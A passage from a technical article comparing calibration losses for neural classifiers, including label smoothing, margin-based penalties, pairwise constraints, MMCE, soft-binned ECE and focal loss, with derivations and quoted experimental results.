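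Zhou and colleagues show that label smoothing is the same as adding one term to the ordinary NLL:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = \alpha\,(z_y - \bar z)$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class. When the network is right, the true class is also the top class, and this term is identical to MaxSup. When the network is wrong, the term lowers the true class's logit and raises the wrong top logit, which widens the wrong class's lead. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification.

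The name overstates the effect on a single example. If the photograph with logits (6, 3, 1) actually shows a dog, the NLL narrows the cat's lead at a rate of 1.90, and the extra term with $\alpha = 0.1$ widens it at a rate of 0.10, so the network still corrects its mistake, but slightly more slowly. The effect was also small in experiments at normal settings. Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on ImageNet with each part of the term separately. Accuracy was 74.2 per cent with plain NLL, 75.9 with full label smoothing, 76.0 with only the part that acts on logits below the true one, and 76.1 with MaxSup. With only the error-amplifying part, it fell to 73.6.

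Label smoothing does more harm to the ranking of predictions. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, study systems that answer only when confidence is high enough. They show that, averaged over the true label distribution, label smoothing pushes the top logit down by

$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

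where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. The push is stronger on predictions that are likely to be right. Among predictions with similar confidence, the good ones therefore lose confidence relative to the bad ones.

Xia and colleagues tested this on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes, accepting the most confident tenth of the predictions, 9,088 in all. Of these, 168 were wrong after ordinary training, 470 after label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 905 with $\alpha = 0.3$. Most of the additional errors were on sketches, which the network had not seen in training. Ranking predictions by their largest logit, after dividing each prediction's logits by a measure of their overall size, recovered much of the lost performance. MaxSup's penalty does not depend on the label, so it should avoid this imbalance, although Zhou and colleagues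 focus on accuracy and the quality of the learned features.

The entropy penalty, also called the confidence penalty, acts on the probabilities directly. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of the output distribution, $H(p)$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) subtract $\beta H(p)$ from the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalises peaked distributions more. On handwritten digits, a network trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) produced probabilities close to 0 or 1. Both label smoothing and the entropy penalty gave smoother distributions.

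The derivative of the penalty $-H$ with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k(\log p_k + H)$. It shrinks toward zero at high confidence, much like the derivative of the probability gap. The table gives the derivatives of the four penalties for cat, dog and fox, each with a weight of 1.

| Penalty | At logits (6, 3, 1) | At logits (12, 6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 0.095, −0.090, −0.006 | 0.0050, −0.0049, −0.00005 |
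| Entropy | 0.164, −0.133, −0.031 | 0.0152, −0.0148, −0.0005 |
| Logit gap | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| MaxSup; label smoothing if the photograph shows a cat | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |

Pereyra and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only when entropy falls below a threshold. They wanted it to interfere little early in training, when the network should learn quickly, and more near the end, when it overfits. The threshold seemed to speed up training, but it added a setting to tune, and they used the simpler version in most experiments. Margin-based label smoothing applies a similar threshold to the logits.

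### Margin-based label smoothing

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, start from the vector of distances between the top logit and every logit:

$$d_k = \max_j z_j - z_k$$

For logits (6, 3, 1), the vector of distances from the largest logit is (0, 3, 5). The top class's distance is always zero, and the next smallest distance is the logit gap, the difference between the top two logits. If every distance is zero, all the logits are equal and each of the $K$ classes has probability $1/K$.

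Their argument is that label smoothing, focal loss and the entropy penalty all approximate a penalty that pushes every distance to zero. For label smoothing they prove it. Up to constants, label smoothing adds to the NLL a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution $u$ to the prediction $p$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Writing the softmax out gives

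$$D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,p) = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \bar z - \log K$$

The logarithm of the sum of exponentials lies between the top logit and the top logit plus $\log K$, so the divergence is within $\log K$ of the average distance, $z_{\max} - \bar z$. For (6, 3, 1), the average distance is 2.67 and the divergence plus $\log K$ is 2.72. The difference of 0.05 is the negative logarithm of the confidence, so it shrinks as confidence rises.

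The argument is looser for the other two losses. The entropy penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the prediction to the uniform distribution, which cannot exceed $\log K$, whereas distances can grow without limit. The two penalties have their minimum in the same place, but far from it the entropy penalty's push fades while the distance penalty's stays constant, as the table above shows. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right, is only an upper bound on the NLL with an entropy penalty.

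Liu and colleagues object to the constant push because it continues however small the distances already are, always towards the uninformative answer of $1/K$ for every class. In practice the NLL counteracts this push, and with label smoothing the two balance at a fixed distance, such as 5.25 for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.05$. But that distance is the same for every training photograph, whether the cat in it is clear or doubtful, and for every wrong class, such as dog or fox.

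Their replacement allows any distance up to a margin cap $m$ and penalises only the excess:

$$L = \text{NLL} + \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\; d_k - m)$$

When every distance $d_k$ is within the cap $m$, only the NLL contributes to the gradient. Otherwise, the penalty adds a derivative of $-\lambda$ for the logit of each class with $d_k > m$, and $\lambda$ times the number of such classes for the top logit. For example, if the logits are 12 for cat, 6 for dog and 2 for fox, and $m = 6$, the distances are 0, 6 and 10, so only the fox is beyond the cap. The penalty lowers the cat's logit, raises the fox's and leaves the dog's unchanged, so the gap between cat and dog narrows only because the cat's logit falls. The penalty does limit the top-two gap, but it applies to the least likely classes first and the runner-up last.

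The formula for the margin penalty contains a sum over classes, but the reported results imply an average. With $m = 0$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and 200 classes, a sum would push the top logit down at a rate of 9.95. The NLL can push a logit up at a rate of at most 1, so the network would learn nothing, yet Liu and colleagues report 65 per cent accuracy at this setting. With an average, the case $m = 0$ is exactly the MaxSup penalty. The top logit appears in every distance, so differentiating the formula shows that the penalty acts on it. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe the penalty as having no effect on the top logit and criticise it for failing to restrain overconfidence there. Their criticism would hold only for an implementation that treats the top logit as a constant.

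Park and colleagues' own loss keeps the threshold, but its push on the less likely classes grows with the distance beyond it, so a prediction slightly over the threshold gets only a small correction. The loss also reduces the top class's target once that class's logit is far enough above the lowest one.

### How much confidence the cap allows

If no distance exceeds $m$, confidence is highest when every distance equals $m$. Each of the other $K - 1$ classes then has $e^{-m}$ times the probability of the top class, which gives

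$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m}}$$

The limit is about 0.978 with ten classes and $m = 6$, the value Liu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10. It is about 0.991 with 200 classes and $m = 10$, their choice for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. The penalty is soft, so a prediction can exceed the limit, but this increases the loss.

Capping only the runner-up's distance would be a looser constraint. At $m = 6$ the runner-up must keep at least 1/403 of the top class's probability, but the other eight classes could shrink to almost nothing, so confidence could reach 0.9975. Capping all the distances makes all nine other classes keep that minimum share, which leaves about nine times as much probability outside the top class.

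The limit on confidence therefore depends strongly on the number of classes. Using $m = 6$ would limit confidence to 0.67 with 200 classes and to 0.29 with 1,000. The larger margin for Tiny-ImageNet makes sense because many more classes share the probability outside the top one. A cap that applied only to the runner-up would not need a larger margin for more classes.

### What happens when the margin changes

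Liu and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.1 and chose $m$ on validation data. They also varied $m$ for a ResNet-50 on two datasets. The limits in this table come from the formula above, and the ECE values come from their tests.

| Dataset | Margin cap | Limit on confidence | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.978 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.99999998 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | no penalty | none | 5.85 |
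| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 | 0.005 | 7.70 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 0.991 | 1.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 0.9999996 | 2.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | no penalty | none | 3.73 |

Calibration was poor at small margins, best at a middle value and somewhat worse beyond it. The best value was similar on validation and test data, so a user can choose the margin without seeing the test set. Liu and colleagues say that even a badly chosen margin beats the other calibration losses, but at $m = 20$, label smoothing had a lower ECE than the margin loss on CIFAR-10 (2.79 per cent), and focal loss had a slightly lower one on Tiny-ImageNet (2.96 per cent).

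At $m = 20$, the penalty limits confidence to 0.99999998, which is no real restriction, but it still cut ECE on CIFAR-10 by almost half. The cap on confidence may therefore explain only part of the method's benefit. The penalty may also stop the logits from growing throughout long training, as weight decay does.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a positive margin also made ECE much less sensitive to the penalty weight. With their penalty at $m = 0$, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.3 increased ECE from 2.5 to 21.9 per cent. Label smoothing showed a similar rise, from 3.2 to 18.0 per cent, which supports the claim that the two methods are nearly equivalent. Accuracy stayed between 65 and 66 per cent in both cases. The rise in ECE is probably due to underconfidence, because a constant push with a large weight holds down the confidence of every prediction, including easy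 ones.

The same penalty can be applied to each pixel in image segmentation, where the network classifies pixels individually. Murugesan, Liu and colleagues (2022) apply it to five medical image datasets in *Calibrating Segmentation Networks with Margin-based Label Smoothing*.

### Pairwise constraints

Instead of measuring every distance from the top class, a loss can act on all pairs of classes. Cheng and Vasconcelos, in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks by Pairwise Constraints*, published in 2022, turn a problem with K classes into K(K − 1)/2 two-class problems, such as "cat or dog, given that it is one of the two". The network's answer to each depends only on the difference between two logits:

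$$\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_i - z_j)}}$$

With logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, the pairwise probabilities are 0.953 for cat against dog, 0.993 for cat against fox and 0.881 for dog against fox. Cheng and Vasconcelos prove that the whole probability vector is correct exactly when all the pairwise probabilities are. The pairwise probabilities fix the ratio between any two class probabilities, and since the class probabilities add up to 1, these ratios determine them all.

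The method adds two terms to the NLL. The first covers pairs that include the true class and is an ordinary two-class NLL, so minimising it increases the true class's lead. The second covers pairs of wrong classes and pushes the two probabilities in each pair towards being equal. If a photograph shows a cat, the first term increases the cat's lead over the dog and the fox, and the second brings the probabilities of dog and fox closer together.

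On a correctly classified photograph, the first added term rewards a wider top-two gap, so Park and colleagues object that the method raises the target of a class that may already have too much confidence. The added terms narrow the gap directly only when the network is wrong. Suppose the network ranks cat first and dog second. If the photograph shows a dog, the first term raises the dog's logit and lowers the cat's. If it shows a fox, the second term pulls cat and dog together.

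The second term can still limit confidence indirectly. Once the network classifies the training data correctly, the easiest way to lower the NLL is to scale up all the logits, which also increases the differences between the wrong classes' logits. For a cat photograph, doubling the logits from (6, 3, 1) to (12, 6, 2) raises the second term from 1.13 to 2.02.

This makes the smaller probabilities less accurate. In the earlier batch of near-identical photographs, 94.7 per cent show cats, 4.7 per cent dogs and 0.6 per cent foxes. The correct probability for dog against fox is 0.88, but each cat photograph pushes the model's estimate towards 0.5. Cheng and Vasconcelos justify the 50–50 target on the grounds that nothing else is known about the two wrong classes. That is reasonable for a single labelled photograph, but over the whole batch it conflicts with their theorem, which requires the probability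 for every pair of classes to be correct.

In experiments, the method reduced confidence in wrong answers. With a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, the pair probabilities for misclassified images became much less extreme. Among a few misclassified CIFAR-10 images, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.71 for an aeroplane classified as a bird, and from 0.96 to 0.58 for a deer classified as a horse. The extra terms added less than 10 per cent to training time with up to 512 classes, because the network already computes the logits they need.

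Cheng and Vasconcelos expected pairwise constraints to help most with many classes and few examples, since the NLL does little to determine how a network divides probability among the wrong classes. They tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, averaging over five runs. The benefit grew as the number of classes rose and as the number of examples fell. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with pairwise constraints on 10,000 images had a lower ECE than an ordinary one trained on 50,000.

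## How does the penalty interact with the negative log-likelihood?

A penalty on the top-two gap pulls the top two classes together whether the top class is right or wrong. The gradient of the NLL depends on the label, so the penalty opposes the NLL on some examples and reinforces it on others.

In this example, the photograph has logits (6, 3, 1) for cat, dog and fox, and the probability-gap penalty has weight λ = 0.1. The table shows how fast each term in the loss changes the logit gap between cat and dog, per unit of step size.

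| True class | NLL | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.101 | −0.018 | +0.082 |
| Dog | −1.899 | −0.018 | −1.918 |
| Fox | −0.899 | −0.018 | −0.918 |

If the photograph shows a cat, the penalty cancels 18 per cent of the NLL gradient. If it shows a dog or a fox, the penalty acts in the same direction as the NLL but adds only 1 or 2 per cent to the gradient. The penalty therefore matters mainly on examples the network already gets right, which are nearly all the examples late in training.

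The effects of the penalty and the NLL also match only partly when the prediction is wrong. If the photograph shows a fox, both terms narrow the gap between cat and dog, but the penalty raises the dog's logit while the NLL lowers it. If it shows a dog, both terms raise the dog's logit until it exceeds the cat's. After that, the penalty lowers the dog's logit while the NLL continues to raise it.

### The best prediction with two classes

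With only two classes, it is possible to calculate where the two terms balance. Take another batch of near-identical photographs, which all get the same prediction, and let a fraction $q$ of them show cats, where $q$ is at least one half. If the network gives "cat" a probability $p$ of at least one half, the probability gap is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, and the average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) + \lambda(2p-1)$$

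Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q - p = 2\lambda\,p(1-p)$$

Without the penalty, the right side is zero and the best prediction is the true probability, $p = q$. With $q = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the equation becomes $p^2 - 6p + 4.5 = 0$, whose root below 1 is $3 - \sqrt{4.5}$, or about 0.879. Predicting 0.879 therefore gives a lower expected loss than predicting the true probability of 0.9, so the loss is no longer proper.

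The bias is larger for less certain predictions. A true probability of 0.99 leads to a prediction of 0.988, but 0.7 leads to 0.655. If the true probability $q$ is close enough to 0.5, the prediction is a tie. Just above $p = 0.5$, the slope of the loss is $2 - 4q + 2\lambda$, which is negative only if $q$ is above $(1+\lambda)/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prediction is therefore 0.5 for any batch with 50 to 55 per cent cats.

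A post-hoc correction could undo part of this bias. Above the tie, each true probability has its own biased prediction, so a flexible calibrator could map 0.879 back to 0.9. A single temperature could not correct every prediction, because restoring 0.9 requires a T of 0.90 and restoring 0.7 requires a T of 0.76. No post-hoc correction can separate the batches that ended in a tie, because their outputs are identical.

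### Memorised labels

Now suppose the network has memorised a single photograph of a cat. The label is certain, so $q = 1$, and the loss is $-\log p + \lambda(2p - 1)$, with slope $-1/p + 2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 or less, the slope is negative for every $p$ below 1, so the best prediction is exactly 1, as it would be without the penalty. If $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, the best prediction is $1/(2\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, the best prediction is a tie between the two classes.

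Both gradients shrink together. For a memorised cat image, the NLL widens the logit gap in proportion to $1-p$, while the penalty narrows it in proportion to $2\lambda p(1-p)$. The penalty's gradient is therefore $2\lambda p$ times the NLL's, which never exceeds 0.2 when $\lambda = 0.1$, however confident the network becomes.

Raising the weight does not solve the problem. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the prediction for a memorised label stops at 0.83, but a batch with 90 per cent cats gets only 0.62, and every batch with up to 80 per cent cats gets a tie. The probability-gap penalty thus biases predictions that were already calibrated and, at moderate weights, does not correct memorised ones.

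### The same calculation for other penalties

A penalty on the logit gap does not weaken at high confidence. Without a cap, it balances the negative log-likelihood at $p = q - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the predicted probability of a memorised label ($q = 1$) stops at 0.9, but every calibrated prediction above the point where the top two classes tie is also lowered by 0.1.

A cap removes most of that bias. Let the penalty be $\lambda$ times the amount by which the logit gap exceeds $m = 6$. With two classes, this is the same as margin-based label smoothing, because there is only one other class to measure the gap from. A logit gap of 6 corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 0.9975. For any true probability up to that value, the NLL reaches its minimum before the penalty applies, so the best prediction is the true probability. For a memorised label, minimising the NLL increases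 the gap until it reaches 6. The gap stops there because the NLL gradient has a magnitude of only 0.0025, while the penalty has a constant gradient of 0.1 in the opposite direction.

The table compares these optima with those of the entropy penalty and label smoothing, all with a weight of 0.1.

| Term added to the NLL | True 0.55 | True 0.7 | True 0.9 | Memorised label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
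| Probability gap | 0.50 | 0.655 | 0.879 | 1 |
| Entropy | 0.545 | 0.683 | 0.879 | 0.99995 |
| Label smoothing | 0.545 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Logit gap, no cap | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Logit gap, capped at 6 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.9975 |

The entropy penalty gives memorised labels a finite optimum, but only at a logit gap of about 10. Label smoothing does better for memorised labels and produces a tie only when the true probability is 0.5, though its bias is larger in the middle of the range.

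In the capped case the weight hardly matters. Any $\lambda$ above 0.0025 stops a memorised label at the same place.

The cap limits overconfidence but does not measure it. If a network has memorised its training set and is right on 95 per cent of new photographs, a confidence of 0.9975 on all of them is still almost five points too high. Choosing $m$ on validation data ties the cap to actual accuracy. The margin resembles a temperature in this respect, since both are single numbers chosen using examples outside the training set.

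### What these optima leave out

The calculations assume that training runs until the loss is as low as possible and that the network can output any prediction for each input, neither of which is true of a real network.

Training stops long before any probability reaches 1. If the logits could move freely, the probability-gap penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ would slow the growth of a large gap by a fifth. Reaching a given gap would take 1.25 times as many steps, or the gap after the same number of steps would be smaller by $\log 1.25$, about 0.22. This effect is small, since a gap of 6 would become 5.78, which would lower the confidence from 0.9975 to 0.9969.

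Regularisation could make the penalty's effect on the gap larger. Weight decay keeps the logits finite, so even for a memorised example, the gap stops growing when the NLL gradient balances the decay. A penalty that weakens this gradient makes the gap settle at a smaller value. How much smaller depends on the network and the amount of decay, and can only be determined by experiment.

The examples also share weights, so a penalty on one photograph changes the predictions for others. Even a proper loss no longer guarantees calibration when the model can't fit each example separately. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only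 produce a smooth curve, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. Always predicting one half would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for two classes, a model trained with a strictly proper loss is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions could lower its expected loss on new data. That loss is very different from the training loss when a network has memorised a small dataset. The two are nearly the same for a model trained on a huge dataset, and they suggest that this is why many recent networks are well calibrated without any special loss.

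*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) demonstrates both situations with one kind of model, in experiments where the true probabilities were known. It reports good calibration when the labels were redrawn from those probabilities at every epoch, which amounts to unlimited data. With one fixed set of labels, the models were calibrated early in training and memorised the labels later. The table's columns for true probabilities therefore describe early training and very large datasets, and the last column describes long training on a small dataset. A top-two penalty does the most harm in the first situation, where ordinary training already works.

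### Adding an estimate of calibration error

A penalty on the gap lowers confidence whether or not the model is overconfident. Another family of losses adds to the NLL an estimate of the calibration error in each training batch. This estimate compares confidence with correctness, so in principle these losses can raise confidence as well as lower it.

The first to become widely known was the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), from Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*. Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. MMCE compares every pair of predictions in a batch of $n$:

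$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,e^{-|r_i - r_j|/0.4}$$

The exponential gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence, so it groups predictions as bins do, but without sharp edges. If all the predictions in a batch have the same confidence, MMCE is the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence. For example, if ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.95 and nine are right, MMCE is 0.05, and it falls to zero if the confidence drops to 0.9. The one wrong answer lowers the confidence of the nine right ones, which cannot happen with the NLL because it treats each example separately.

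If the tenth prediction is right too, MMCE is again 0.05, but now it reaches zero only when the confidence rises to 1. The term therefore pushes in the same direction as the NLL. Kumar and colleagues state that at 100 per cent training accuracy, MMCE aligns with the NLL and cannot prevent overfitting.

Training batches contain fewer mistakes than test batches, so weighted MMCE gives right and wrong answers equal total weight when a batch contains both. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE was 4.3% with the NLL alone, 3.2% with plain MMCE and 1.2% with weighted MMCE. But the weighted term no longer measures calibration on the training batch. In a batch with nine right answers out of ten, it is lowest at a confidence of 0.5, not 0.9, as if half the answers were wrong. Some of its advantage may therefore come from penalising high confidence.

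*Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) stays closer to ECE. Ordinary ECE assigns each prediction to exactly one bin, and its gradient carries no information about moving the prediction to another. The paper's soft-binned ECE lets each prediction belong partly to several bins, and its share in each falls off smoothly with distance from the bin's centre. The second loss, soft AvUC (accuracy versus uncertainty), rewards low entropy on correct predictions and high entropy on wrong ones, with a gradual transition between low and high entropy.

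*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) proposed the multi-class difference of confidence and accuracy (MDCA), a loss that needs no bins. For each class, it takes the average probability that the network gives the class across the batch and subtracts the share of the batch that belongs to the class. The loss is the average absolute difference over all classes, so it covers the runner-up and the rest as well as the top class.

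MDCA misses some kinds of overconfidence because it averages over the whole batch. Suppose a batch has 50 photographs of cats and 50 of dogs. The network answers "cat" on 50 and "dog" on 50, always with a probability of 0.99, but misclassifies ten cats and ten dogs. Its accuracy is 80 per cent and its confidence is 99 per cent. The average probability of "cat" is still 0.5, which equals the share of cats, so MDCA is zero.

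### Why the signal disappears

All these terms depend on the network's mistakes on the training data. When the network classifies every training example correctly, the accuracy in every bin is 1 and the calibration error is the average of one minus the confidence, so the network can lower it only by becoming more confident. Soft AvUC also rewards only low entropy when there are no wrong answers. MDCA goes to zero as each predicted probability approaches its label.

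*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) relates the training ECE to the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The paper proves that once every training margin is positive, the training ECE lies between $Q/K$ and $(K-1)Q$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $Q$ is the average of $e^{-\text{margin}}$ over the training set. As minimising the NLL widens the margins, the training ECE therefore shrinks exponentially, even without a calibration term. The bound does not guarantee a low ECE on new data, where some margins are negative. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained with the optimiser Muon had wide training margins and a training ECE near zero, but its test ECE stayed high.

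Karandikar and colleagues had the same problem. With the NLL as the main loss, their network for CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 0.45 per cent on the training set and 6.9 per cent on the test set. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.05 and 2.7 per cent. On ImageNet, which the network did not memorise, the ECE was higher on the training set (4.3 per cent) than on the test set (3.3 per cent).

### Training on a held-out split in alternation

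Their solution, interleaved training, split the training set into a large part and a small held-out part, and split each epoch in the same way. The first part of the epoch minimised the NLL on the large part. The second minimised the soft calibration loss on the held-out part, where the network still made mistakes, so the loss could detect overconfidence. They used this only when training with the NLL on the two CIFAR datasets, the cases where memorisation had occurred.

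The table shows results for MMCE and the soft losses when each is added to the NLL. Kumar and colleagues measured ordinary ECE, while Karandikar and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of samples and squared the differences before averaging, so the numbers can be compared only within each paper.

| Added loss | Dataset and network | ECE, before and after (%) | Accuracy, before and after (%) |
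|---|---|---|---|
| MMCE (Kumar and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3, 1.2 | 93.1, 93.4 |
| MMCE (Kumar and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 19.6, 6.9 | 67.0, 67.7 |
| Soft AvUC | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 9.1, 6.1 | 78.7, 78.6 |
| Soft-binned ECE | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 9.1, 6.9 | 78.7, 77.7 |
| Soft AvUC | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 5.6, 5.9 | 95.5, 95.4 |
| Soft-binned ECE | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 5.6, 5.8 | 95.5, 95.4 |
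| Soft AvUC | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.8, 2.3 | 75.8, 75.6 |
| Soft-binned ECE | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.8, 3.1 | 75.8, 74.7 |

Alternation helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. The best-known result of Karandikar and colleagues, an 82 per cent reduction in ECE on CIFAR-100, also involved replacing the NLL with focal loss. Focal loss alone reduced ECE from 9.1 to 4.7 per cent, and adding soft AvUC reduced it to 1.6, with accuracy 0.6 points lower than with the NLL. They report that their methods reduce accuracy by less than 1 per cent, which holds for most of these results, although soft-binned ECE lost 1.1 points on ImageNet.

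The effect of MDCA similarly depends on the main loss. Adding it to the NLL lowered the ECE of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent. The ECE of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 fell only from 9.3 to 9.0 per cent, and ECE on 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts, rose from 14.8 to 16.5 per cent. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues got their best results with focal loss, where adding MDCA lowered the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 2.3 to 0.7 per cent. This combination had test errors close to those of other calibration losses. For example, its error with the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 was 7.2 per cent, compared with 7.1 to 8.4 per cent for four other losses.

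Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) made a more even comparison in *ESD* by holding out a tenth of the training data for every calibration loss they tested. Their own loss, the expected squared difference, sorts the predictions by confidence and compares the running total of correct answers with the running total of confidence. It has no bins or kernel width to tune.

| Loss | CIFAR-10: ECE, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: ECE, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-100: ECE, accuracy (%) |
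|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 5.5, 92.9 | 23.8, 68.4 | 10.3, 75.8 |
| NLL with MMCE | 4.9, 91.5 | 13.9, 66.5 | 3.8, 74.3 |
| NLL with soft-binned ECE | 4.9, 91.6 | 14.7, 67.3 | 4.3, 74.4 |
| NLL with ESD | 3.1, 92.1 | 13.6, 67.4 | 1.8, 74.6 |

Every loss improved calibration on all three datasets but lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Part of the drop came from how Yoon and colleagues chose their settings, which was to take the lowest validation ECE among those that lost less than 1.5 per cent accuracy. Another part probably came from the data split, which left a tenth fewer examples for training with the NLL. ECE improved least on CIFAR-10, as Karandikar and colleagues also found.

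Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the softening is needed by adding ordinary ECE, which has sharp bins, to the NLL on CIFAR-100. With batches of 512 examples, this lowered ECE from 22.4 to 14.6 per cent, about as much as the softened losses had in the main experiment. With batches of 128, ECE was still 21.0 per cent. Noisy estimates from small batches seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the sharp edges of the bins.

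One argument for calibration losses is that they do not need a separate calibration set. Holding out data for the loss weakens this argument, because the same examples could have been used to fit a temperature. Training with the calibration loss is also more likely to overfit these examples, because it adjusts millions of weights to them, while temperature scaling adjusts one parameter.

Two recent methods differ in their use of held-out data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on a loss with temperature-like parameters, and uses held-out inputs only to set those parameters. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) use no held-out data. They train the network and a calibrator together on the same batches with the same cross-entropy, but give the calibrator a lower learning rate. The calibrator can be the network's own last layer.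 They report accurate, well-calibrated networks on three image datasets. Since neither the loss nor the data has changed, the loss on a memorised label is still lowest at a probability of 1, so any improvement must come from the path training takes towards that optimum and where it stops.

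## Why do some calibration losses reward a larger gap?

A loss that lowers confidence can lower it too far. Focal loss often does, and dual focal loss is meant to correct this by rewarding a wider gap. Some recent losses for models that match images to text also reward wider gaps, because these models can be underconfident to begin with.

### Focal loss

Focal loss was designed for object detection, where easy background regions far outnumber the objects. It multiplies each example's NLL by a weight that shrinks as the true class's probability $p_y$ grows:

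$$L_{\text{FL}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and 3 is a common choice for calibration. For the photograph with logits (6, 3, 1), the weight at γ = 3 is 0.87 if the photograph shows a dog and 0.00015 if it shows a cat.

The weight itself depends on the prediction, so the gradient does not shrink by exactly the same amount. Focal loss multiplies the NLL gradient by

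$$r(p_y) = (1-p_y)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p_y\,(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y$$

With γ = 3, this factor is 1.13 at a true-class probability of 0.2, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.0006 at 0.947. The network therefore keeps learning from photographs it misclassifies but barely widens the gap on those it already classifies well.

Focal loss slows the growth of the gap but doesn't stop it, because the loss on a memorised label is still lowest at a probability of 1. With two classes and freely moving logits, the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, about $\gamma + 1$ times more slowly than under the NLL. When the gap under the NLL has reached 12, the gap under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is about 3.7, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.976.

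The drawback is that focal loss is not proper. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of 100 identical inputs, 80 of which are positive. The NLL is lowest at a prediction of 0.8, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a little over 0.62.

This bias is useful if it offsets overconfidence from memorisation, but harmful if there is little overconfidence to offset. Komisarenko and Kull trained a ResNet-50 with several values of γ, then found the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation data. A temperature below 1 means the network was underconfident.

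| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Focal, γ = 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

With γ = 3, the network was almost calibrated on Tiny-ImageNet but clearly underconfident on CIFAR-10.

Underconfidence is more likely when training stops before the network has memorised much. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. On CIFAR-10, their four networks had an ECE of 2.0 to 3.0 per cent with the NLL and 4.0 to 5.7 per cent with focal loss. The networks trained with focal loss were underconfident and needed temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9. On CIFAR-100, where the NLL networks were more overconfident, focal loss reduced ECE for three of the four.

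### A confidence-raising map and a proper loss

Komisarenko and Kull explain this behaviour by splitting focal loss into two parts. They prove that it equals a proper loss applied after a fixed map that raises confidence. If $q$ is the network's output, the map divides each probability by the gradient factor above and rescales the results to add up to 1:

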